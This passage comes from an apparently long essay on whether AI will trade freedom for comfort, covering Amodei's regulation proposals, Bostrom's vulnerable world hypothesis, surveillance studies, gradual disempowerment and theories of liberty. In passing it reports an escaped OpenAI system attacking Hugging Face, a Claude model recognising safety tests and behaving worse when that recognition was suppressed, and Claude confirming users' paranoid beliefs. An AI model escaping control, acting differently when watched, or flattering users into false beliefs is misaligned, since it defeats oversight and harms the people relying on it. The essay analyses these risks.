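Amodei wants the law to limit this power to those four dangers and to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His plan regulates developers and does not require the government to watch individual users. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the plan still went far beyond what Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

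David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, said in August that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, would create long queues of models awaiting approval and handicap the United States against China. According to Sacks, Amodei believes the most advanced AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies believe it is too powerful to centralise. Kahn replied that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow more rules than AI companies do under federal law.

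Amodei answered the charge of self-interest in a post on X, writing that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers disclose their safety practices, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Such exemptions are a fair answer to the claim that all regulation protects incumbents, but only as long as legislators keep them.

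By September, Amodei also wanted the leading companies to slow down, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's escaped system had attacked Hugging Face in July (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

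A second essay followed on 30 November, along with a rule that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic gives something up by waiting, so the delays are better evidence of sincerity than the essays, but it chose their length and can change it.

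The remaining problem is who should set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself. Mowshowitz (2026), who also worries about AI safety, judged a leaked draft bill from Anthropic "not clearly superior to passing nothing" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, because the bill would have overridden so much state law.

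### Whether Amodei proposes the comfort-for-freedom trade

Amodei worries more about people using AI to seize power than about lone attackers. He writes that a government could use AI to read everyone's communications and list the people who disagree with it, including those who have never said so openly. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest threat, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. He calls mass surveillance and mass propaganda by a government against its own people "bright red lines".

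He also explains why existing law may not be enough. The Fourth Amendment to the American constitution restricts government searches, but it probably does not stop officials from recording what people say in the street. Until recently nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and estimate each speaker's loyalties. Reason (2026) reported in February that Amodei said this would "make a mockery of the Fourth Amendment". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, replied that his department would never conduct mass surveillance that violated the amendment, because it is illegal. His reply does not address surveillance that the law permits, which is Amodei's main concern.

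In the June essay, Amodei proposes to protect citizens by barring police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data in bulk from private companies and by banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

If AI permanently reduces the demand for human work, Amodei would support a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. But he writes that people's need for meaning, purpose and agency is ultimately more important than income, and he wants democratic institutions to keep control. Altman's comparison with peasants describes Amodei's position poorly, because he does not offer comfort in return for obedience and he opposes the surveillance that would make such a bargain enforceable.

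Altman's criticism applies more strongly to other parts of the programme. Amodei thinks governments may need tougher measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but does not say what they would be. He also wants a coalition of democracies to share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries. Its members would gain great power over outsiders who cannot vote in their elections. Amodei hopes to reduce this danger by admitting any country that accepts the coalition's standards, including its ban on AI-powered repression.

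Anthropic does not appear to have answered Altman's September warning directly. Amodei's August post on X, written a week before Altman's interview with Senra, was a reply to the investor Gavin Baker. Amodei described concentrating AI through regulation or distributing it widely as "a false choice". He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do.

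Amodei made a fuller statement on 25 November, after Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought advanced AI might eventually take over decisions that humans make now. In a post reported by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He also accused unnamed rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

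The rivals agree on a good deal. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) notes that Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that powerful AI should remain under human control and international oversight. Karpf reported that Altman also responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow development. They still disagree, mostly about how dangerous a model must be before its developer should withhold it, and who should decide.

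### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn and cannot put back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be due more to luck than to caution.

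His best-known example is an imaginary history of nuclear weapons. A real bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large organisation can produce, but physicists did not know this in advance. Suppose they had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have hidden such a simple method for long, and among billions of people somebody would have used it on a city.

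Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing acts that nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably stops states from harming one another. People also have such varied motives that a few would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them too. AI could produce a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that causes such devastation by default, even if AI is not one itself. For instance, it could make it easy to design a virus.

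He considers four remedies: restricting technological development, reducing the number of people with destructive motives, greatly improving preventive policing, and building effective global government. He doubts that the first two would work as general solutions, because stopping every dangerous line of research everywhere would be very hard, and even a large fall in the number of would-be attackers would leave some. Slowing particular dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones could still help.

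Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what sufficient policing might require. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, computers analyse the recordings, and officials look more closely when the software finds something suspicious. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of world economic output. It would protect against a nuclear bomb that was easy to make because it could catch people while they were preparing, even if the threat of later punishment would not deter them.

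Bostrom's argument for mass surveillance is conditional, though readers often take it for a recommendation. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary if a particular kind of black ball existed, such as a biological technology with which one person could kill billions. Bostrom considers protection from such dangers a considerable reason to want comprehensive surveillance and global governance. But he says the strength of that reason depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true, and he does not claim to know that it is. He also discusses the danger that a tyrant could take over the system, even if its builders never meant to use it fully.

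The danger of a permanent worldwide dictatorship is hard to contain, and such a regime could be as bad as some of the catastrophes the panopticon would prevent. Anyone who uses Bostrom's argument to justify surveillance therefore needs to show that a black ball is more likely than abuse of the system built to stop it. Nobody has good estimates of either probability.

### A worked example

An invented example shows why a small risk from each user can justify screening, and why screening has a large cost. Suppose a million people use a powerful AI model. Each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, and each acts independently. The chance that at least one does so is

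1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The average is one catastrophe a year, but some years would have none and others several. Suppose the developer screens all use and stops 99% of attempts. The average falls to 0.01 a year, and the chance of any catastrophe in a given year falls to about 1%. If the screening also wrongly flags 1% of innocent users each year, it flags about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in 10,000 of all the people flagged is a real attacker.

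| Users | Attempts stopped | Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | None | 63% | None |
| 1 million | 99% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 50% | 39% | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 99% | 63% | 1 million |

All these rates are made up. The real chance per user must be far below one in a million for the models released so far, because AI companies have hundreds of millions of users and no such catastrophe has occurred. But the rate could rise as models become more capable, and nobody knows how quickly. Even a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to about 39% over fifty years.

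The 99% figure is also generous. Skilled attackers would try to avoid detection, and if half succeeded, the yearly risk would be 39% instead of 1%. Attempts may not be independent either. If someone published a trick that defeats the screening, many attempts would get through at once. If attempts came in clusters, for instance because one attack inspired others, more years would pass without a catastrophe, but the years with one would be worse.

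Spreading the risk evenly across users or concentrating it in a few makes little difference to the total. Ten users with a 10% chance each would produce a yearly risk of 65% even if everyone else were harmless. But the distribution matters a great deal for policy, because if investigators could identify those ten by other means, nobody would need to screen all million users.

A 1% false-alarm rate per conversation is much worse than a 1% rate per person per year. At the per-conversation rate, a user who had 100 conversations would have about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. The harm also depends on how the developer responds to a false alarm. A biologist whose legitimate question goes unanswered loses some time, but one who is reported to the police could lose much more.

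### What surveillance does to protest and reading

The example counts only the people the system flags. Surveillance can also affect people who are never flagged, because they change their behaviour when they think someone may be watching.

China offers the best evidence on protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023) combined records of almost three million Chinese government contracts with news data on 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology. To test whether this reduced protest, the economists used the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather on the streets. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less.

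The purchases also helped the industry. Companies produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers, in the two years after winning a government contract than before it. Political control and technical progress can therefore support each other, so repression won't necessarily make a country fall behind in AI.

Using the weather makes it less likely that the results reflect differences between restless and quiet places. But the measure of unrest comes from news reports, so it could miss protests that the authorities kept out of the news. China's police and courts punish dissent, and cameras would probably deter fewer protesters in a country where being recognised was less dangerous.

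Surveillance can affect people even without such punishment. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney studied Wikipedia before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed how much internet traffic the United States was collecting. Penney tracked monthly views of 48 terrorism-related articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the articles from keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

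Views fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the revelations, depending on the comparison, and a rising trend turned downwards. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same change. Reading an encyclopaedia article about terrorism is legal, and many of the lost readers were presumably students or people following the news. Penney had only total page views, so he could not ask readers why they stayed away, and changes in news coverage may explain part of the fall. Fear of surveillance is still a likely cause, given the timing and the comparison groups.

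Both studies examined governments that watched whole populations, and neither tested a narrow filter on questions about biological weapons. They are therefore strong evidence against mass surveillance but weaker evidence against Anthropic's classifier. Their findings could apply more closely to the classifier if users did not know what a company records or who may see it. People ask AI models about their health, politics and legal problems, so they may have more to hide from an observer than readers of an encyclopaedia do.

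### Safety without mass surveillance

The most promising way to limit these harms is to monitor the few companies that build the most powerful models instead of everyone who uses the models. An inspector can test a model, examine its developer's security and investigate accidents without reading customers' conversations. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have continuing access similar to an employee's, so they could examine the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this arrangement and wants governments to require it of other companies.

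Tests have limits because a model may recognise them. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested during some safety evaluations. When researchers at the company altered a test model's internal state so that it no longer treated the situation as an evaluation, the model behaved worse. Testing before release also doesn't show what a particular customer will do with a model, so developers would still need to do some monitoring of how models are used.

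That monitoring can be narrow. A classifier can block an answer without sending the user's name to anyone, which makes false alarms much less harmful. But an attacker can keep rephrasing the question, and a developer that keeps no records cannot notice the pattern. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records only of repeated attempts in the most dangerous areas and delete them after a fixed period.

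Warrants could protect people whose records remain. Officials would have to convince a judge that they had good reason to read a particular person's conversations. In the worked example, only one flagged person in 10,000 is an attacker, so a flag alone would be a very poor reason and investigators would need other evidence. Requiring it would protect nearly all the innocent people but slow the search for the attacker. A warrant rule would do little if agencies could buy the same information from a data broker, a route Amodei proposes to close.

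Outside auditors could check whether companies and officials follow such rules, including who opened which records and why. But a company that chooses its auditor and can end the arrangement has some power over what the auditor reports. Legislation could remove that power, though an auditor chosen by the government might overlook the government's own abuses. That risk would be lower if the auditor reported to a legislature and a court as well as to ministers.

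Some dangers are easier to stop with controls outside AI. A biological attacker may need made-to-order genetic material, and relatively few companies sell it. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. American federal law did not require them to screen orders. Mandatory screening would affect far fewer people than monitoring AI users would, and it would work whichever model the attacker had used. Amodei supports it in addition to safeguards on AI.

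Open-weight models are the hardest case for all these proposals because developers cannot easily monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Amodei therefore wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release. He says he has never favoured banning open-weight models, and in a July statement Anthropic called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei accepts that the testing would work only if China took part, but he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it has no interest in biological terrorism either.

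Without such an agreement, checks on American developers would mainly gain time, since the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. Governments could use that time to screen orders for genetic material, repair software and prepare vaccines. If a dangerous model became freely available before those defences were ready, governments would face much more pressure to monitor individuals.

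## Losing freedom gradually, with nobody seizing it

People could also lose their freedom without a dictator or a rogue machine taking it. They would hand decisions to AI one at a time because it made each one better or cheaper, and they would end up comfortable but unable to change how their society works. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in work, culture and government. The Polish article behind the September headline is closer to this idea than Altman's X post is, since Sulikowski writes of people giving up their liberties without noticing.

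### Tocqueville's guardians and Huxley's rewards

This fear is much older than AI. In *Democracy in America*, the French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1840 that he expected despotism in democratic nations to be milder than the tyranny of the Roman emperors but to reach much further into daily life. An emperor could rob or kill his subjects, but he left most people's private business alone. The new power would provide for everyone's security, supply their needs, manage their main concerns and help them enjoy themselves, as long as it alone decided what their happiness consisted of. Tocqueville compared it to a parent who never wants the children to grow up.

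Force does little to keep these people obedient. They live apart from one another, absorbed in family, friends and small pleasures, so they have few allies to resist with. Minor rules rarely force them to act, but constantly get in their way. In the translation in Liberty Fund's *Tocqueville on the form of despotism the government would assume*, this power "does not break wills, but it softens them, bends them and directs them". Because people give way in small matters every day, they lose the habit of deciding anything. Tocqueville thought this more dangerous than having to obey on a few important occasions.

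Tocqueville didn't think elections would cure the problem. Voters would console themselves with having chosen their guardians and then go back to depending on them, and people who had stopped running their own affairs would choose badly. He still much preferred an elected guardian to an unaccountable one, but he doubted that elections and this dependence could last together, because bad government would drive the nation either to create freer institutions or to submit to a single master. His remedies included elected local bodies, private associations, independent courts and, above all, a free press.

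In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), rulers keep people from being free, but they seldom need force to do it. Huxley (1958) described their methods in *Brave New World Revisited*. They breed people in bottles for a fixed caste and condition them to accept their place in it. Recordings teach people the official beliefs in their sleep, and regular doses of a drug keep them happy. Punishment is rare and generally mild.

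Huxley argued that rewards control people better than punishment, which stops a behaviour for a while but leaves the wish to repeat it. He therefore thought the future would look more like his novel than like George Orwell's *1984*, in which fear of punishment controls nearly everyone. His example was the Soviet Union of the 1950s, which paid its scientists well and left them fairly free as long as they kept out of politics.

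Huxley's record as a forecaster is mixed. He called it a "pretty safe bet" that every overpopulated, underdeveloped country would be under totalitarian rule within twenty years, but Indian voters removed their government in a free election in 1977. The Chinese evidence on facial recognition and protest suggests that punishment hasn't become obsolete either.

Tocqueville's citizens stop governing themselves and so lose the ability to, while Huxley's never want to govern themselves. But both societies still depend on human labour, which AI could replace.

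### What happens when institutions stop needing people

Ball describes rulers who no longer need soldiers, officials and taxpayers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary competition could lead to a similar result without any ruler seeking it. They argue that people influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. People also supply work and cooperation that these institutions need, which gives the institutions a reason to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

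In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. People earn money by working, and companies make what people will pay for. If AI does the work more cheaply, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Managers who insisted on checking every AI decision would lose business to those who did not. Workers and employers would also invest less in skills they expected machines to take over, making people even easier to replace.

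Comfort can hide this change. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60 of them for their work. AI then raises output to 1,000, and people receive 180 through dividends and state benefits. They are three times as rich, but their share has fallen from 60% to 18%, and whoever controls the other 82% decides most of what the economy makes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and it is the part of their argument closest to the trade of freedom for comfort. They also describe a worse outcome, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy and necessities become unaffordable, while virtual entertainment and pleasant drugs may stay cheap.

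Governments would also depend less on their citizens, for the reasons Ball gives. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

The effect on culture is less obvious. Ideas and customs have always needed people to keep them alive, so those that ruined the people who held them tended to die out. This check weakens if AI systems can create ideas and pass them to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies can now take on the role after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early case of a cultural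 pattern that persists partly because machines reproduce it easily.

Each loss can make the others worse. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for further automation, and people who get their news and companionship from AI may be less inclined to object. Remedies can also backfire. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they now rely on the state for money while it no longer needs their taxes.

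People might also notice too late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. For much of the transition, workers would have good reason to welcome it.

This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has observed the whole process. It requires AI to become better and cheaper than people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could lead voters to demand an interruption while they still had the power to get one. But the argument doesn't require anyone to be malicious, and people as a whole could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

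### The comparison with oil

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare income from AI to income from oil. Countries rich in natural resources often do less for their ordinary people than countries with more varied economies. One explanation is that they become rentier states, which live on resource income instead of taxes and so gain little from investing in their citizens. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies with labour-replacing AI to face the same incentive, with far higher stakes. In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago argued that oil is a better comparison than the plough or the steam engine because developing artificial general intelligence takes immense wealth and a few organisations will control it.

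The research on oil is divided. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. He found at least some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduced people's demands, oil money paid for stronger security forces, and oil wealth did not move people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make them press for democracy.

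Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing countries can mislead, because a country may be both undemocratic and dependent on oil for some older reason, such as a weak state that never developed other industries. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and estimated how each would have developed without its resources. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian, and in many of their tests it was associated with more democracy.

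In a 2014 reply, Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross argued that oil began to harm democracy in developing countries only after governments took over the industry and its income in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. If they are right, the danger from AI depends heavily on who collects the income. Private companies now collect most of it, which leaves governments more dependent on taxpayers than an oil state is but gives the companies more influence over governments.

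Norway is the best-known exception to the curse. When it found its first large oil field in 1969, it already had free elections, independent courts and a capable civil service, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. The government puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad and limits how much of the fund it spends each year, so Norwegians still pay high taxes. This is encouraging for established democracies. But Norway's government still needs its people's work, so its experience doesn't show what would happen in a democracy whose government didn't.

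The small monarchies of the Persian Gulf come closer to that situation. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, and citizens receive generous benefits and public jobs but have little say in government. This resembles trading freedom for comfort, except that the ruling families were in power before the oil money came, so citizens had no democracy to give up. The oil evidence therefore supports a warning to countries with weak institutions better than a forecast for every country.

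### A president who follows ChatGPT-7

Altman described his own version of gradual disempowerment on 22 July 2025, when an audience member at a conference on bank regulation asked what kept him up at night. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he first named an enemy misusing superintelligence, then loss of control. The third danger, which he found harder to imagine, was that AI models could "kind of accidentally take over the world" without ever turning against anyone. They would become so deeply embedded in society, and so much smarter than people, that people would have to rely on them without understanding them.

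He explained this with chess. After IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a person and a computer working together could beat either one alone. Altman said this lasted two or three months, until computers were so good that human help made them worse. It actually lasted for years, and two amateurs using ordinary computers won an open tournament in 2005, eight years after Kasparov's defeat. But Altman is right that human help eventually made computers play worse, and this weakens a common hope that people will stay in charge by letting AI suggest options and making the final choice themselves. Once human choices make the results worse, people have to accept worse results to keep making the decisions.

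Altman's present-day example was young people who say they can't make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything and doing what it advises. He called this "really common" but gave no figures. He said it felt bad and dangerous, even if the advice was better than a therapist's. His long-term example was an American president who can't do better than follow the recommendations of a future ChatGPT-7, but can't understand them. He also imagined handing OpenAI over to the system. He said each such decision might be right, but together they would transfer much of society's decision-making to something people don't fully understand. He was giving his own view, not describing his rivals' plans or the public's fears, and he didn't say how likely this outcome was.

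In October 2025 Altman returned to the idea on Conversations with Tyler. He said a model that talks to the whole world and learns from it might subtly convince everyone of something without anyone intending it. The host, Tyler Cowen, was less worried because he had found as a professor that people are hard to persuade. Altman also said "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become the first big company with an AI chief executive. Three months earlier he had used almost the same step as an example of how things could go wrong. He may well have meant both, since a company that expects AI to make better decisions has a strong reason to let it make them, even if its chief executive worries about what happens when everybody does the same.

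### What people hand over to Claude

The best evidence on how people already defer to AI comes from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, press them to rank economic needs above nature, or write a public comment for them that does not express their view.

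Conversations rarely show what somebody truly values, so the study mostly measured whether an exchange could lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from none to severe. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

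| What the study measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs of actual distortion of beliefs | 0.048%, about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs of actions against the user's own values | 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% of conversations on the subject |
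| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | Below 1% of conversations on the subject |

Severe cases were rare, but at the same rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

Users usually asked for the responses they got. Some had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and came back each time for the next instruction. A few later regretted sending them and said things like "it wasn't me". Others sought confirmation that conspirators were watching them, and Claude gave it. Most users who came to hold such distorted beliefs showed no regret.

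Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave more approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to the average conversation. Approval was lower when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but not when they had come to believe something false. AI companies use people's preferences to train their models, so a company that trained on approval alone could make its assistant more disempowering while believing it was improving the product. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that its scores did not strongly favor or penalize disempowering answers.

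The problem may be growing. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers could not tell which of these explained the increase.

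The main figures cover one company's product in one week, and newer models may behave differently. The researchers saw each conversation by itself and could not follow what users did next, so they probably missed many people who regretted taking Claude's advice. Their AI ratings came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Anthropic was also studying its own product, although it published unflattering findings.

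Low rates of bad conversations are weak evidence against the gradual disempowerment of society that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people could think clearly when they use AI and still lose their jobs and political influence. Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible link between individual AI use and this wider loss of influence. Before AI competes with people directly, people who work with AI will compete with people who don't. If those who work with AI win, but their work doesn't reflect their own values, more of the economy and culture will drift away from what people want.

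### Votes, wealth and expert advice

If AI left most people without wages, they could still vote, and they would have strong reason to elect a government that taxed AI and shared the proceeds. But it is unclear who would make a government respect the election result if it no longer needed officials, soldiers or taxpayers to cooperate. Pensioners show that people can keep political influence without working, since most no longer do paid work and politicians in rich democracies still compete for their support. However, those countries still depend on everyone else's work.

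Property could also protect people, because shares in AI companies would pay dividends whether or not their owners worked. But most people own few shares, and even large owners can lose their position when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the writer Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich and comfortable for generations even as they lost influence. Even if people kept their property, it is unclear how those who had no part in running an AI economy would keep their influence over those who did.

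More hopefully, wealth could make people more independent. Someone with savings can leave a bad employer, hire a lawyer or spend time on politics. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers it possible that AI will create a world of abundance with unprecedented freedom. He treats the destruction of democratic institutions as an unlikely but severe risk. How independent wealth makes people depends largely on whether anyone can take it away. Savings give people more independence than a monthly payment that a minister can stop. Anyone making the hopeful case needs to explain what would keep people's wealth secure once they had little to bargain with.

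People have also long relied on others who know more. Patients follow advice they could not have worked out for themselves, and drivers with satellite navigation do not need to know how to steer by the stars. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others or losing a skill is disempowering only when people can no longer see their situation accurately or act on their own values.

Americans already rely on experts at the Federal Reserve, where Altman described his worry. Few of them could judge its decisions on interest rates, but other economists criticise those decisions in public, and Congress can change the Fed's powers. The president in Altman's scenario could also stop following ChatGPT-7. But no human adviser would understand its recommendations well enough to criticise them, and stopping would mean making worse decisions than a rival country that carried on. Independent AI systems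 could check one another's advice, but it would still be unclear what people should do when the systems agree and nobody can tell why.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and developing AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't. Tocqueville's local bodies and associations are a more modest remedy. They give people decisions of their own to make, which addresses the loss of practice in decision-making that better AI advice would make worse. A society with superintelligent advisers could keep such bodies if it accepted that they would sometimes make worse decisions than a machine would.

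## Whether the trade would be worth it, and whether people would take it

A reasonable person might trade freedom for comfort if people who keep deciding for themselves sometimes end up worse off. Altman assumes in his comparison with well-fed peasants that this would be a bad trade.

### The case for accepting it

The case for the trade starts from well-being, or how good a life is for the person living it. Hedonists believe that only pleasure and pain determine well-being. If they are right, a healthy, rich and contented population does not live in a dystopia, whatever it has given up, and even the society in Huxley's *Brave New World* is doing fairly well. People who aren't hedonists can also find this persuasive. The parents of a child with leukaemia would give up a lot of privacy for a cure, and hardly anyone would tell them they had chosen badly.

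Many people would also lose less in the trade than it seems. One vote almost never decides a national election, and a large part of the world's population can't vote out its government. A poor person in a dictatorship who accepted the trade would gain medicine and an income, and would give up a say in government that they never had.

Wealth also brings freedom. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen judges people's freedom by their capabilities, or what they are actually able to do or be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat. Sen describes how, when he was a boy in Dhaka, a Muslim labourer named Kader Mia came into the family's garden bleeding from a stab wound. Mia's wife had begged him not to go into a hostile area during the riots, but he needed the work because his family had nothing to eat. He died of the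 wound. Mia was legally free to stay at home that day, but he was too poor to do so. AI that made everyone rich would give people like him choices they have never had.

People already seem to be making a version of the trade. Many Americans who worry about AI use it regularly, including for questions about their health and budgets, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). Economists who rely on revealed preference, the idea that choices show what people value, could conclude that these users don't value their privacy highly.

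Sen's work gives little support to anyone who wants to give up political freedom, though. He argues that no major famine has ever occurred in a working democracy, because rulers who face voters and a free press have a strong reason to prevent famine. Political freedom therefore helps keep people fed. This also answers the point about the single vote, because millions of votes together give politicians a reason to care whether people are comfortable, even though one vote alone is worth almost nothing. Sen also warns that people who have long had little learn to want little, so their contentment is weak evidence that they are doing well.

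The trade makes sense only if people can't get the comfort without giving up the freedom, and nobody has shown that they can't. Rich democracies have cured diseases and raised incomes while holding elections, and Altman promised in April that people's "agency" would grow along with their prosperity.

### Freedom under a kindly master

Whether people would lose freedom depends on what freedom is. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known account of freedom as non-interference, which he called negative liberty, in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. People have negative liberty to the extent that nobody stops them from acting. Berlin recognised that this does not require democracy, since an easy-going despot might leave people alone more than an elected government would. He later compared freedom to the number of doors open to a person. Losing the wish to go through a locked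 door doesn't make someone freer, so Huxley's citizens are not free merely because they have everything they want.

Philip Pettit, another philosopher, objects that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. In *Republicanism* (1997) he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave is free by the standard of non-interference, but has to keep the master in a good mood because the master could start giving orders at any time. Pettit therefore defends freedom as non-domination, meaning that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with them, whether or not anyone uses it. He also thinks a law can interfere with people without dominating them if they control the law through elections and courts.

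Suppose one company's AI pays every household a generous income, runs the clinics and schools, and gives excellent advice. It has never censored anyone or treated a customer badly. But the company can change or end the service whenever it likes, and no court or election can overrule it.

| Situation | Freedom as non-interference | Freedom as non-domination |
|---|---|---|
| The company provides everything and never interferes, but could stop at any time | Free | Not free |
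| It cuts off one household out of spite | Less free, if the household has no other way to live | Not free, as before |
| It refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, under a law that voters can change | Slightly less free | Free in this respect |
| Customers can easily move to any of several independent rivals | Free | Much freer than with one company |

Cutting off a household's payments is the hardest case for Berlin's account of liberty, because it does not, strictly speaking, prevent anyone from doing anything. But Berlin allowed that poverty could count as a lack of liberty when other people's arrangements caused it. If the company's machines had taken the jobs people used to live on, ending the payments would be much closer to interference than to ending a gift.

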